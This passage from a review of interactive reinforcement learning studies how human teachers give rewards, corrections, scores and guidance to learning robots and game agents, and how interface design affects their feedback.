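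The people in that experiment judged a different dog each time and might have removed the loops if they had seen a dog exploit them. In a later experiment, 180 people therefore trained dogs that did learn, over ten simulated days. Four of the six learning algorithms tried to maximise reward, while the other two treated each response as evidence about the behaviour the teacher wanted, much as Advise does. All six learned to stay on the path about equally well, but only the latter two reliably learned to enter the house. People did not reduce their rewards for steps along the path when the dog exploited those rewards. The same general pattern appeared with dogs that never tried random actions and with learners drawn as children.

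People seem to expect the same when they receive feedback. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* that people interpret punishment as a message, and expect harmless punishments that communicate something to work as well as harmful ones.

Designers should therefore avoid algorithms that simply add up teachers' rewards. A learner that goes in circles while its teacher keeps praising it is a clear sign of this mistake. Asking teachers to be stricter is unlikely to fix the problem, because people who watched the loops happen did not change their rewards.

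Teachers who use rewards as messages can mean different things by them. When Ho and colleagues grouped the 39 people by their responses, they found two large groups. Fifteen people rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 rewarded the dog for being on the path at all, even if it was walking away from the house. A learner that treats every reward as feedback on the move will misinterpret the second group, who were giving feedback on the dog's position. The instructions should therefore tell teachers which kind of feedback the learner uses.

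This evidence is also in some tension with the idea behind COACH. If people rewarded only improvement, praise for routine steps would fall to zero. But in a version with 41 people where the dog performed perfectly for seven days in a row, rewards fell steadily and were still clearly positive afterwards. COACH can handle this, because extra praise for a correct step only strengthens it. A learner that treats every reward as a sign of correctness can handle it too, but if a formerly bad dog were praised for taking the long way round, that learner would wrongly treat the longer route as correct. Neither paper compares the two approaches with the same untrained teachers.

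### What people expect from a weak or a strong robot

Guidance avoids some of these ambiguities, since a teacher who names an action doesn't have to decide how much praise it deserves. But the teacher must still decide when to step in, and this too depends on what the learner has done before. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, had 60 people supervise a robot arm that placed coloured shapes into matching holes. When participants thought the arm was about to make a mistake, they could move it to the right place by hand, a correction much like guidance.

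Each person supervised 64 trials. The robot's plan would succeed in only 25% of them for half of the participants, and in 75% for the other half. Contrary to their expectations, Wang and colleagues found that people trusted the weak robot too much and missed its mistakes, and distrusted the strong one and interrupted it without need.

| | Weak robot (25% planned successes) | Strong robot (75% planned successes) |
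|---|---|---|
| Planned failures that people did not correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Planned successes that people corrected anyway | 2.0% | 9.8% |
| Approximate number of errors in 64 trials | 5.7 | 5.2 |

The last row can be calculated from the other two, since the weak robot planned 48 failures and 16 successes and the strong robot planned 16 failures and 48 successes. Overall, people were right about 91% of the time with the weak robot and 92% with the strong one. The robot's record changed the kind of error people made, but a designer who looked only at overall accuracy would conclude that it made no difference.

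Wang and colleagues suggest that people expect more of a good robot and step in at the first sign of trouble, but give a poor one more leeway. The timing fits this explanation. When the arm moved directly or in an easily readable way, people stopped the strong robot with about 15% of its path left and the weak one with about 4%. Needless corrections varied widely between people, so a few anxious supervisors may account for many of them.

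People with the weak robot also had more corrections to make, about 43 each compared with 20 for the strong robot, and might have missed some because they were tired. However, across the whole study people missed more corrections in the first half than in the second, and tiredness would produce the opposite pattern.

A more serious limitation is that the robot was not learning. Wang and colleagues told participants that it was learning and that they would earn more if it succeeded, but it followed fixed plans throughout. People with the weak robot corrected it dozens of times without seeing any improvement. If the robot had improved, their expectations would presumably have changed during the session, and the typical error might have shifted from missed corrections to needless ones.

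These errors matter most to a designer who wants to treat silence as approval. With the weak robot, about 21 trials per person passed without a correction, and the robot was heading for a failure in about five of them, so silence was misleading roughly a quarter of the time. With the strong robot, the share was about 1%. Wang and colleagues report the opposite pattern (4% for the weak robot and 7% for the strong one) and advise designers to be more wary of silence when the robot is good. Their figures are incompatible with the error rates in the table and the planned number of failures, so it seems safer to distrust silence while the robot is still bad. The learner can treat uncorrected attempts from that period as unlabelled, and start counting silence as weak approval once most of its attempts succeed.

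To address needless corrections, Wang and colleagues suggest that a competent robot could occasionally make a harmless mistake on purpose, to lower people's expectations. They did not test this, and it would waste time and might teach people to ignore real mistakes. Recording what the robot had planned to do would be less risky. If its plan for a corrected attempt would have succeeded, the correction may reflect the supervisor's caution, and the robot should not learn from it that the plan was wrong.

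### Yes or no, or a score out of ten

The answer format can also make a teacher look inconsistent. A yes-or-no answer leaves little room to vary, but it cannot distinguish a near miss from a complete failure. In *From "Thumbs Up" to "10 out of 10"*, Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023) measured how much less consistent people are when they give a score instead. They showed 90 online workers 200 three-second clips of a robot arm trying to press a button. Half answered "good" or "bad", and half gave a score from 0 to 10. The second hundred clips repeated the first hundred, without the workers being told, so the researchers could check how often people agreed with themselves.

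| Answer format | How close the two answers had to be | Average agreement | Agreement if people answered at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good or bad | Identical | 76.3% | 50% |
| Score from 0 to 10 | Identical | 25.2% | 9% |
| Score from 0 to 10 | Within 1 point | 58.2% | 26% |
| Score from 0 to 10 | Within 2 points | 77.7% | 40% |

The last column assumes that random answers would use every option equally often. People favour some answers, so the true chance figures are probably higher. Even so, 76.3% and 77.7% are not quite equivalent, because two scores within two points of each other are easier to get by luck than two identical yes/no answers. Scores thus seem to contain at least as much stable information as yes/no answers, provided that the learner ignores small differences. Yu and colleagues also found no significant difference in how well the two formats tracked the quantities that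 TAMER, COACH and policy shaping are meant to learn, and scores took hardly any longer to give (the whole session lasted about 30 minutes in both groups).

Any designer can easily get a rough estimate of a teacher's accuracy by repeating clips, even without an answer key. If each answer is right with probability C, and errors are independent, a person gives the same answer both times with probability C² + (1 − C)². Agreement of 76.3% corresponds to a C of about 0.86, which a designer could enter into Advise. This estimate is probably too high, because a repeated misjudgement counts as agreement.

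People's standards also drifted as they rated the clips. The robot's behaviour was exactly the same in both halves, yet 74 of the 90 people changed their average answer noticeably, and 48 of them became more generous. After a correction for multiple tests, the change was significant for 27 of the 45 people who gave scores and 15 of the 45 who answered good or bad. This drift cannot be a response to a better learner, as it might be in live training.

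Inconsistent scores can be corrected after they are collected. Yu and colleagues' method, STEADY, assumes that a person's scores come from two overlapping groups, one for behaviour they approve of and one for behaviour they don't. It estimates the two groups from the scores and converts each score into a yes or no with a degree of confidence. A 6 from someone who rarely scores below 5 can then count as disapproval. In a robot reaching task with feedback from non-experts, learners trained on the converted scores did better than those trained on raw scores or on yes/no answers.

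Another remedy is to help people score consistently by their own standard. The interface in *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (2023) shows four earlier attempts beside each new one, with the scores the person gave them. Two are ones the learner estimates to be about as good as the new attempt, and two contain similar movements. People can revise the old scores or skip an attempt they find hard to judge. A simulated robot learned to press a button from about 300 scores, but only a handful of people tried the interface, and the study did not compare it with scoring without the examples.

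People's ratings differ more when they choose their own scale. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) asked eight people to rate clips of simulated robots, using as many rating classes as they liked and adding new ones as needed. Participants used between 4 and 12 classes, some containing many clips and others only one. They also often gave different ratings to clips that the environment scored similarly, but these ratings were not necessarily inconsistent. For example, the researchers had asked participants to prefer slow, controlled movements, which the environment's score may have weighted differently.

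The R4 algorithm accommodates individual scales by using only the order of the classes, so it doesn't matter whether someone's best class is called 4 or 12. It repeatedly takes one clip from each class, ranks the clips by the reward it currently predicts, and adjusts its predictions to bring that ranking closer to the person's. With these eight people's ratings, R4 produced better learners than an earlier method that assigns each class a fixed range of values. A clip that is alone in its class takes part in every comparison, so a single careless rating can have a large influence. A designer could merge such a class with its neighbour or ask the person to rate the clip again. Because the ratings were for recorded clips, it is unclear how people would use their scales while watching a learner change.

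People disagree about how much credit a partial success deserves, even on a fixed scale. In *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies* (2025), Georgiou, Wang and colleagues had 36 people score a robot from 1 to 10 as it played Set, a game of finding three matching cards. Nearly everyone gave successes a 10, but scores for failures varied widely and averaged 4.2. Nine people based partial credit on how many of the right cards the robot had picked, seven on how many of the matching rules its cards satisfied, and 20 on both. Each person's scores closely followed their own rule, so people were individually consistent even though they disagreed with one another.

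Georgiou and colleagues used each person's rule to generate training data for a simulated learner, which learned the game significantly better from some reasonable rules than from others. Familiarity with machine learning or with the game did not predict who had a good rule, so recruiting experienced teachers would not have solved the problem. Averaging several people's scores would also mix rules that measure different things. If the designer knows which kind of partial success matters for the learner, it is better to tell teachers before they start.

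When people don't know how to award partial credit, comparing two attempts may be easier than scoring one. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021), people used a slider to show how strongly they preferred one of two movements. The robot learned significantly better from the slider than from a plain choice between the two, although people found the plain choice slightly easier.

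## Deciding when the teacher gives feedback

A designer has to decide whether the learner asks for feedback or the teacher volunteers it. Asking brings in more answers, but the teacher may not have much to report at that moment. Coroiu and colleagues compared the two approaches in a virtual-reality experiment, published with their literature review. People who had to volunteer their feedback gave less of it, but it better reflected how safe they had felt.

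### Thumbs up or down beside a conveyor belt

Participants wore a headset and worked at a sorting station in a simulated workshop. A humanoid robot brought them crates, they sorted the contents by colour, and the robot carried the sorted crates to a conveyor belt. On its way it crossed the paths of two other robots. It made a safety stop whenever it came within a metre of anyone, which prevented collisions.

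People gave feedback by answering "Did the robot keep sufficient distance to other actors?" with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. For one group, the question appeared at every third crate that went to the belt. The other group could press a button on the controller to open it at any time. Sessions lasted up to 15 minutes, and afterwards everyone filled in questionnaires on perceived safety, workload and sense of control. Coroiu and colleagues excluded four of the 48 people who finished because they had given no feedback, which left 44.

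| Average per person | Prompted | Volunteered |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 9.2 | 5.2 |
| Share of thumbs up | 93% | 78% |
| Thumbs down (answers × share of thumbs down) | about 0.6 | about 1.2 |

People who chose when to give feedback complained nearly twice as often as those who did not, even though they gave little more than half as many answers. A learner that needs to find out when it comes too close would get more examples of that from them.

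Volunteered feedback also matched perceived safety more closely. According to the researchers' model, a rise of one unit on the normalised safety scale nearly tripled the odds of a thumbs up when people volunteered feedback, but barely changed those odds when the system prompted them. The size of this gap is very uncertain. Each person also rated safety only once, at the end, so the result compares people rather than moments within a session. Those who had felt unsafe gave a smaller share of thumbs up, but this doesn't show that each thumbs down came at the right moment.

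The study also measured the highest threat of collision in the five seconds before each answer. Coroiu and colleagues write that volunteered feedback seemed more sensitive to safety violations, but their estimates for threats to the participant suggest the opposite, if anything. As the threat rose, approval fell slightly when people were prompted and hardly changed when they volunteered feedback. Both patterns are weak enough to be due to chance.

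They found no credible difference in workload or in the time people spent on each answer, and conclude that prompting yields more data without extra effort. That conclusion is a little too strong, because the interval for the difference in workload runs from −0.78 to 0.48, apparently in standard deviations. The prompts could have added a fair amount of work without the experiment detecting it.

Coroiu and colleagues give two reasons why prompted answers may have been so positive. The prompt came when a task had just finished, which may have put people in an approving mood. The question's wording may also have discouraged complaints, because the safety stops always kept the distance technically "sufficient", even when it felt too small. But both groups answered the same question, so the timing explains the gap between them more easily than the wording does. The experiment compares volunteered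 feedback with only one prompting schedule, and a prompt straight after a safety stop might have drawn far more complaints.

The four exclusions make volunteering look more productive than it was. Coroiu and colleagues do not report which group the four people were in, but it is much easier to give no feedback when nobody asks for it. If all four were in the volunteering group, that group averaged about 4.4 answers with them included, and roughly one person in six gave none. The group sizes are also uncertain. The paper reports 23 people who volunteered feedback and 21 who answered prompts, but the averages give a whole number of answers in total only if those two figures are swapped.

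The experiment collected feedback but did not use it to train the robot, which ran on the game engine's navigation software throughout, so participants never saw their feedback change anything. It did not test whether five volunteered answers per person would teach a robot to keep a better distance than nine prompted ones would. In live training, people might volunteer more feedback if the robot visibly improved, and might give up if it didn't.

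### Questions that the learner chooses

Prompting the teacher at every third crate doesn't take into account what the learner still needs to find out. In active learning, the learner instead picks the questions whose answers would tell it most. Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010), in *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, studied how teachers react to such questions. Their robot, Simon, learned categories from labelled examples rather than by reinforcement learning, so the study is better evidence about teachers than about learning speed.

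Simon had to learn, for example, that a "house" is a pink triangle on top of a square. The teacher laid out two paper shapes and said whether they made a house. Simon could ask the teacher to swap one of the shapes for another, which the teacher was free to ignore. Each of 24 people taught four concepts, one in each of these modes:

- **No questions:** Simon only listened.
- **Constant:** Simon asked a question after every labelled example.
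- **Conditional:** Simon asked only when the teacher's examples had stopped being informative, or when few informative ones were left.
- **Invited:** Simon asked only after the teacher said "Simon, do you have any questions?"

Cakmak (2012), in *Guided Teaching Interactions with Robots*, gives the fullest figures.

| | No questions | Constant | Conditional | Invited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions per session | 0 | 6.5 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
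| Share of questions answered | – | 79% | 69% | 66% |
| Teachers whose robot learned the exact concept | 6 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 23 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| Minutes of teaching | 6.8 | 5.5 | 5.7 | 6.3 |
| Control (1 = teacher, 7 = robot) | 2.5 | 4.5 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Difficulty (7 = hardest) | 2.9 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| Enjoyment (7 = highest) | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 6.0 |

Questions helped a great deal. The number of fully successful teachers rose from 6 without them to 24 with them. Part of the gain may be practice, because everyone taught without questions first, and each mode was always paired with the same concept. But practice alone seems unlikely to explain so large an increase.

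When the robot asked no questions, teachers also overestimated how much it had learned. They expected it to identify 88% of future examples correctly, but its accuracy score was 78%, so many stopped too early. When it did ask questions, they underestimated its accuracy by four to six points and kept teaching after it had finished learning. A designer who relies entirely on volunteered input should expect some teachers to stop while the robot still has gaps they can't see.

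Simon's constant questions annoyed some people. One complained that Simon "constantly asked questions, it was annoying", another that the mode "turned my brain off", and a third felt unnecessary. Cakmak and Thomaz (2012), in *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, later summarised the finding as people not enjoying a constant stream of questions. But on average, people found the mode with constant questions easiest and enjoyed it slightly more than teaching without any questions, although the difference in enjoyment was not significant. They also felt less in control, rating this significantly lower than in every other mode.

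These sessions were also too short to show much about how a teacher would feel after an hour, although six or seven questions in five and a half minutes can irritate someone.

The most popular arrangement let the teacher decide when to hear questions. Two-thirds of participants preferred it to the conditional mode, mostly because they liked having control, while the others thought conditional questions took less effort and felt more balanced. Participants were not asked to choose between invited and constant questions. With this control, however, some people forgot to invite questions, and four of the 24 finished without having taught the exact concept.

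People answered a smaller share of Simon's questions when it asked fewer, contrary to what Cakmak and colleagues had expected, apparently because more of those questions were pointless. Simon could ask for only one new shape at a time, so it sometimes had to go through a combination it could already classify to reach one it could not. Such questions made up about 7% of those in the constant mode and 26% of those in the conditional mode, and teachers ignored most of them. Some had already tested Simon on the combination and found that it could classify it. By Cakmak's figures, people answered nearly the same share of the informative questions in both modes, 84% in the constant and 87% in the conditional. Asking less often is therefore not enough to keep people answering if the remaining questions look pointless.

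Teachers also have to recognise when the robot is asking a question. *Transparent Active Learning for Robots*, by Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz, describes an earlier pilot with nine people in which the robot Simon asked questions without words, by pointing at one shape, looking towards a group of others and lighting its ears in the colour it was asking for. Five of the seven people who saw these gestures misread them, for instance by taking red ears as a sign of anger.

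Those five spent an average of 32 minutes teaching four concepts, and their robots reached 71% accuracy. For the two people whose robot never asked anything, accuracy reached 80% in 25 minutes, and for the two who understood the gestures, it reached 94% in 20. The groups are so small that these figures are only suggestive, but asking a question that people misread may well be worse than not asking. The two who understood the gestures still wanted more control over the teaching. The two who had never been asked anything wished the robot would ask questions, or that they could ask it what it didn't understand.

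### What a question costs the teacher

Some questions take much more of the teacher's time than others. Cakmak and Thomaz had 18 people teach a robot named Simon three kitchen skills by moving its arm. After two demonstrations of each skill, the teacher invited questions, and Simon asked two scripted ones.

| What the teacher had to do | Example | Seconds to ask | Seconds to answer | Votes for smartest | Votes for easiest |
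|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge a movement | "Can I pour cereal like this?" | 14.1 | 3.3 | 3 | 10 |
| Demonstrate a movement | "Can you show me how to add salt from here?" | 7.4 | 24.1 | 2 | 3 |
| Say whether a feature matters | "Can I pour at different heights?" | 9.6 | 7.2 | 13 | 5 |

A request to judge a movement is a request for reward. The teacher watches for 14 seconds and answers in three, which takes about as long in total as a question about a feature, whose answer can apply to many movements. Questions about features were harder to follow, and the experimenter had to step in and repeat some of them. However, the differences in ease were not significant, and each kind of question always went with the same skill, so the skills may account for part of these differences.

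Limiting answers to yes or no also lost information. One person said yes to a way of pouring cereal, then explained in the questionnaire that it would only work with a full box. An interface that accepted "sometimes" or a short comment would have let them express this when they answered.

### Explaining the problem before asking

A learner can also tell the teacher what it is unsure about and let the teacher choose the input. *Robots That Know What to Ask* tested this in a user study where people gave demonstrations by guiding a robot arm carrying a mug. The method identifies features that vary widely between demonstrations, such as the distance to a laptop. People tend to keep a feature steady if they are paying attention to it. Wide variation can mean that the teacher doesn't care about the feature or overlooked it, so the robot asks to find out which.

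Twelve people taught the robot in three ways, in varying order. In one, it only asked for a demonstration. In another, it first carried the mug along the path it currently rated best. In the third, it said it was uncertain how to handle a particular feature and asked for a demonstration focused on that feature. The researchers made sure the robot always named the right feature, so the study does not test what happens when it names the wrong one.

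New demonstrations given after an explanation improved the robot's performance only when the learning algorithm gave more weight to the feature named in the explanation, on the assumption that the teacher had concentrated on it. Performance rose by 0.021 on a normalised scale with this weighting and fell by 0.017 without it. It also fell by 0.018 with no context and by 0.016 after the shown motion, but the algorithm did not initially use the weighting in those two conditions. When the researchers applied it to all three, the differences were no longer significant.

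Most of the benefit thus seems to come from how the learner interprets the input. A robot that has asked about the laptop has good reason to interpret the next demonstration as an answer. The same should apply to reward, where a learner often can't tell which part of its behaviour a "no" refers to, but the study did not test this.

The explanation changed what people paid attention to. Most reported concentrating on the named feature, whereas after being shown a motion they often misidentified the problem. The explanation did not make teaching feel significantly easier, with an average workload of 25.6 out of 100 compared with about 28 in the other two conditions. Five people preferred the explanation, five preferred the shown motion and two preferred neither. Some liked that the shown motion gave them a concrete path to correct.

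People also interpreted the robot's wording differently. When it said it was uncertain about the distance to the laptop, some demonstrated a safe working distance and others kept as far away as they could. A question such as "How close may I pass to the laptop?" might avoid this, and the researchers suggest combining the name of the feature with a picture of the intended behaviour.

### Letting the teacher pause and rewind

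Teachers who volunteer guidance often notice the decisive moment only after it has passed. Burn, Crabbe and Hwa, in *Let’s Do the Time Warp Again*, built an interface that lets them go back to it. They tried it with the video game Frogger, in which a frog has to cross a road and a river. It works like this:

1. The teacher watches the learner practise and presses a key to take control, which pauses the training.
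2. The teacher steps back through up to 50 recent moments and picks one. If the frog has just died, the count starts from its death.
3. The program restores the game and the learner's estimates as they were at that moment.
4. The teacher steers the frog, and the learner updates its estimates after every action with Q-learning.
5. The teacher hands back control, or the frog's attempt ends.

Forty-nine college students, most of whom knew nothing about reinforcement learning, each taught for at most ten minutes. The agents they taught then practised alone and eventually earned an average reward of 41.0 per attempt, compared with 26.4 for agents that never had a teacher. Agents advised by already trained programs reached between 41.8 and 44.8, but those programs had to stay available for much longer.

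Ten minutes of guidance evidently helped a lot in this game. The study doesn't show whether rewinding contributed, because no group gave guidance without it. Burn and colleagues also report no ratings of effort or satisfaction.

Rewinding helps a teacher find the right moment to take over, but it does not help them act quickly afterwards. The game keeps running, and the learner treats every step without a key press as an instruction to do nothing. A teacher who hesitates therefore gives bad advice and also uses up part of their allowance of 5,000 actions. Slowing the game down while the teacher is in control would be a simple remedy.

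It was also hard to tell from the immediate results who had taught well. Learners that performed below average at the end of the teaching session later overtook the others, with final rewards of 42.2 and 39.3. Burn and colleagues suspect these learners' teachers had led them through more of the game. A designer who stops a session because the learner looks weak may cut off useful teaching.

A physical robot can't be rewound, but a teacher could scroll back through a recording and attach a "no" to the exact action that deserved it. This would remove the delay that probably made so many judgements in Mountain Car inaccurate. It would also interrupt the teacher's view of what the robot is doing now, so it suits tasks that can be paused.

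### Choosing an arrangement and checking the log

Volunteered feedback is a sensible default when the learner mainly needs information about rare events that a person will notice, such as a robot coming uncomfortably close. The teachers who never heard a question from Simon showed that it is a poor way to find gaps the teacher can't see. To find those gaps, the learner should ask questions in words, and only when the answer would change what it does. If the designer also wants regular prompts, tying them to events such as a safety stop makes more sense than tying them to the completion of a task.

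Cakmak and colleagues recommend letting teachers who know the task well choose when the learner asks questions. They think beginners are more likely to need a learner that asks questions unprompted, even if beginners like this less. They also advise deciding early whether the teacher or the robot leads, because a teacher who has been in charge for several minutes may be reluctant to follow the robot's suggestions. All of these arrangements can include a button for giving feedback unasked, but none of the studies tested such a combination with a learner that was changing as people taught it.

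The log should record who started each exchange, so that prompted and volunteered answers can be averaged separately. If prompted answers are nearly all positive while volunteered ones include complaints, the prompts are probably coming at the wrong moments. People reward more than they punish anyway, so the designer should look at the difference between the two averages. The designer should also count the people who volunteer nothing and keep them in the averages.

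When a teacher starts answering a smaller share of the learner's questions, the teacher may be tired or the questions may have become pointless. The designer can distinguish these cases by having the learner save its own prediction before each question. If teachers mostly skip questions the learner could already have answered confidently, the designer needs to change how questions are selected. If they also skip informative questions, they may need a break or may not have understood what the learner was asking.

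When teachers can rewind, the distance they go back shows how late they notice a problem. Someone who regularly goes back three seconds would probably also press an ordinary reward button too late, and the designer can use that delay to correct the timing of their other feedback.

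## Keeping teachers engaged without making their feedback worse

People who teach by reward tend to give a lot of feedback early and much less later. Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, saw this among several hundred science museum visitors who trained an agent to play a version of Super Mario. The number of steps with feedback rose at first and then dropped sharply. Researchers have tried to prevent this drop with graphs, leaderboards, notifications and agents that misbehave. Several of these attempts increased feedback, but few produced clearly better agents.

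### When a fall in feedback matters

Teachers may give less feedback over time because they have less to correct. People who trained virtual dogs, for example, gave smaller rewards as good behaviour became routine. By contrast, in Sophie's Kitchen, where most learners failed many times before baking their first cake, the rate of reward rose for most of the session. Teachers may therefore be responding to how much is left to teach, although the tasks also differ in other ways.

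The effect of a teacher's silence depends on the algorithm. TAMER ignores silence, so a satisfied teacher can stop giving feedback without undoing what the agent has learned. A learner that adds the teacher's reward to its total reward will gradually lower the value of an action once the teacher stops praising it.

Losing a teacher's interest is harmful only if the agent still makes mistakes. A designer can check for this by saving a copy of the agent when feedback becomes less frequent and testing it without a teacher. If the copy already does the task well, the designer has little reason to ask for more feedback.

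### A graph of uncertainty and a graph of the score

Li, Hung and colleagues, in *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework* (2013), tried to keep people involved by showing them more about the agent. They recruited 70 people from more than ten countries to train TAMER agents over the internet to play Tetris. They excluded 19 who either never started or came back under the wrong ID and trained more than one agent. The other 51 could train as often as they liked for seven days.

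The agent chose where each falling piece would land. The teacher pressed one key to reward the last placement and another to punish it, and could press repeatedly for a stronger signal. Li and colleagues randomly assigned people to one of three interfaces. The first was plain, the second had a bar graph above the board showing how uncertain the agent was about each placement, and the third had a similar graph of the lines the agent had cleared in each game. The learning algorithm used neither graph, so the graphs could affect the agents only by changing the teachers' feedback.

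| Compared with the plain interface | Plain | Uncertainty graph | Score graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 16 | 19 | 16 |
| Time spent training | – | 128% more | 220% more |
| Pieces placed during training | – | 274% more | 565% more |
| Key presses | – | 390% more | 165% more |
| Key presses per piece (plain = 1) | 1 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Lines cleared per game by the finished agent | 927 | 645 | 1,242 |

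People with the uncertainty graph gave the most feedback and trained the worst agents. Engagement looks different when measured by key presses per piece, which is calculated from the two rows above it in the table. People with the score graph pressed keys less than half as often per piece as people with the plain interface. They gave more feedback in total only because they trained for much longer. These ratios are rough because a few very long sessions could dominate the averages. The longest ran to about 20,000 pieces, while everyone with the plain interface had stopped by 2,800.

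The way Li and colleagues calculated uncertainty may explain why the extra feedback did not help. They compared the current board with the three most similar boards that had already received feedback:

U = 0.55 · d₁ + 0.30 · d₂ + 0.15 · d₃

Here d₁ is the distance to the most similar of these boards, and d₂ and d₃ are the distances to the next two. If the distances are 10, 20 and 40, the uncertainty is 0.55 × 10 + 0.30 × 20 + 0.15 × 40 = 17.5. When the teacher presses a key, the current board joins the list at a distance of zero, and the uncertainty falls to 0.30 × 10 + 0.15 × 20 = 6, whether or not the key was the right one. The bar is also tallest for boards unlike any the teacher has judged before, including messy ones that a competent agent would rarely reach.

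A teacher can shrink the uncertainty bar by giving any feedback, but can raise the score only by getting the agent to play better. Li and colleagues connect their results to a maxim from research on organisations, "you get what you measure", meaning that people try to improve the number they are shown and pay less attention to other goals.

To look for signs of this, Li and colleagues examined which boards people had given feedback on. The software described each board by 46 features, such as the height of each column. The researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of features that vary most, and plotted every board on the top two. The first combination mainly reflected how high the stack was and how many holes it had, and the second reflected whether the stack was higher in the middle or at the sides.

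Over the first 600 pieces, the three groups gave feedback on similar boards. After that, people with the score graph concentrated on boards between these two extremes of shape. People with the uncertainty graph gave feedback on a much wider range of boards, including many with stacks that were high in the middle. Li and colleagues doubt that this helped the agent. Within the uncertainty group, teachers who gave more focused feedback had better agents.

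This fits the idea that people were pressing keys to shrink the bar, but cause and effect could also run the other way, because an agent that plays badly builds more odd stacks for its teacher to judge. The two combinations also capture only 54% of the variation between boards. Li and colleagues did not measure how often each group pressed the right key, which would be a more direct test.

The differences in how well the agents played were not statistically significant when each graph was compared with the plain interface (p = 0.267 for the score graph and p = 0.24 for the uncertainty graph). Li and colleagues do not report a test comparing the two graphs with each other, though that difference was the largest. Judging by these p-values, a study would need roughly 300 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting differences of this size.

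All the tests were also one-tailed, meaning they checked for a difference in only one direction. This halves the p-value when the result goes the way the researchers predicted. In two-tailed tests, the p-value for the increase in key presses would be about 0.03 for the uncertainty graph and 0.07 for the score graph. A one-tailed test is especially hard to justify for how well the uncertainty group's agents played, because Li and colleagues had predicted that their play would improve. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that a graph can get people to teach more, but only suggestive evidence that the choice of graph affects what the agent learns.

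Even if the score graph helps, it requires a task with a score, and a designer who has a score can also let the agent learn from it directly. Human teaching is most needed for tasks without a score, where the graph can't be used.

### Teachers who thought they were only commenting

A year earlier, Knox and colleagues tested whether people would give more feedback if they did not know they were teaching. Teachers might give less feedback once the agent did reasonably well, while people who thought they were commenting on a recording would have no reason to do so. But people who knew they were teaching might pay more attention and train better agents.

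In the experiment, 27 students knew that a Tetris agent was learning from them, and 30 believed they were critiquing a recording of an agent learning. In fact, every agent learned from its student. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they gave feedback or in how well their agents played.

Failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none, so Knox and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The hypothesis of no difference between the groups predicted the data 4.28 times as well as the hypothesis of some difference for the agents' play, and 4.67 times as well for the frequency of feedback. Values above 3 usually count as substantial evidence. But the calculation assumed that any real difference would probably be large, so a small one could have produced similar figures. Both groups also gave feedback very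 often, which left little room for an increase.

Knox and colleagues conclude that designers don't need to deceive teachers. That seems right, since any small benefit of deception that this experiment missed would hardly justify misleading people.

### An agent that misbehaves when its teacher goes quiet

The second experiment by Knox and colleagues manipulated the agent. They expected people to pay more attention to an agent that played worse whenever feedback thinned out, and expected the agent to learn better from the extra feedback. They divided 79 students into three groups:

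- **Ordinary (19 students):** The agent always made the move it rated best.
- **Reactive (30 students):** The agent made worse moves when its teacher had recently given little feedback.
- **Yoked (30 students):** The agent also made worse moves at times, but followed the record of a teacher in the reactive group instead of its own.

Comparing the reactive and yoked groups shows whether it matters that the bad moves respond to the teacher, or only that they happen.

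The reactive agent chose at random among five moves, ranging from the one it rated best to the one it rated worst, and bad moves were more likely when the teacher had recently given less feedback. To measure recent feedback, the agent kept two running totals. After every piece, it multiplied both by 0.2, added 1 to the first if the teacher had given feedback, and always added 1 to the second. The measure was the first total divided by the second. For a teacher who has responded to every piece, both totals settle at 1.25 and the measure is 100%. If that teacher skips one piece, the measure falls to 0.25 / 1.25, or 20%, which makes bad moves much more likely. One more response brings it back to 84%.

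Across all 79 students, Knox and colleagues found no significant difference in how often people gave feedback. The ordinary agents learned significantly better than the reactive agents (p = 0.015) and the yoked ones (p = 0.024). Deliberate mistakes during the test can't explain this difference in learning, because the researchers switched them off for every agent.

Their claim that misbehaviour increases feedback comes from a second analysis. They limited it to the 16 ordinary, 10 reactive and 10 yoked teachers whose agents cleared more than ten lines per game, arguing that a deliberately bad move stands out only if the agent normally plays well. In this subset, reactive agents received more feedback than ordinary ones, but the difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.1).

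The selection of teachers could itself have produced this difference. Knox and colleagues kept 84% of the teachers with ordinary agents but only a third of those with reactive agents, partly because they also dropped anyone whose counterpart in the yoked comparison had failed. Successful teachers gave more feedback in every group, so the more strictly selected teachers with reactive agents might have given more feedback even if the misbehaviour had no effect on them.

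In their Tetris study, Li and colleagues cite this experiment as showing that such agents received more feedback but performed worse. The feedback result comes from the 36 successful teachers, while the performance result comes from all 79. Among the successful teachers alone, the agents' performance did not differ significantly.

Knox and colleagues offer two explanations for the poorer learning. One is that the feedback was correct but concerned the wrong moves. An agent that makes poor moves on purpose learns to tell poor moves from terrible ones, but it needs to tell the best move from the second best. Its model of the teacher was also fairly simple, so fitting that model to bad moves could make it less accurate about good ones. The other explanation is that the misbehaviour frustrated people and their judgements became less accurate.

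Knox and colleagues propose a test that could use their existing data to show whether the misbehaving agents learned worse because of the moves they made or because of the teachers' judgements. A researcher would keep every move each agent made, replace the teachers' feedback with the output of one fixed scoring rule, and train the agents again. If the misbehaving agents still learned worse, the cause would be their moves, and if the gap disappeared, it would be the teachers' judgements. The researchers leave this test to future work, but a designer could run it on the logs of any interface that keeps teachers engaged but produces agents that perform poorly.

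### Competition between teachers

Leaderboards are a gentler way to hold people's attention, and there is somewhat better evidence that they improve learning. In *Leveraging Social Networks to Motivate Humans to Train Agents* (2014), Li, Hung and colleagues had 85 people train Tetris agents through Facebook. One group had the plain interface and another had the score graph. A third also saw a leaderboard that ranked each person's agent against those of friends and other users. The fourth had the leaderboard and received Facebook notifications about their ranking while away.

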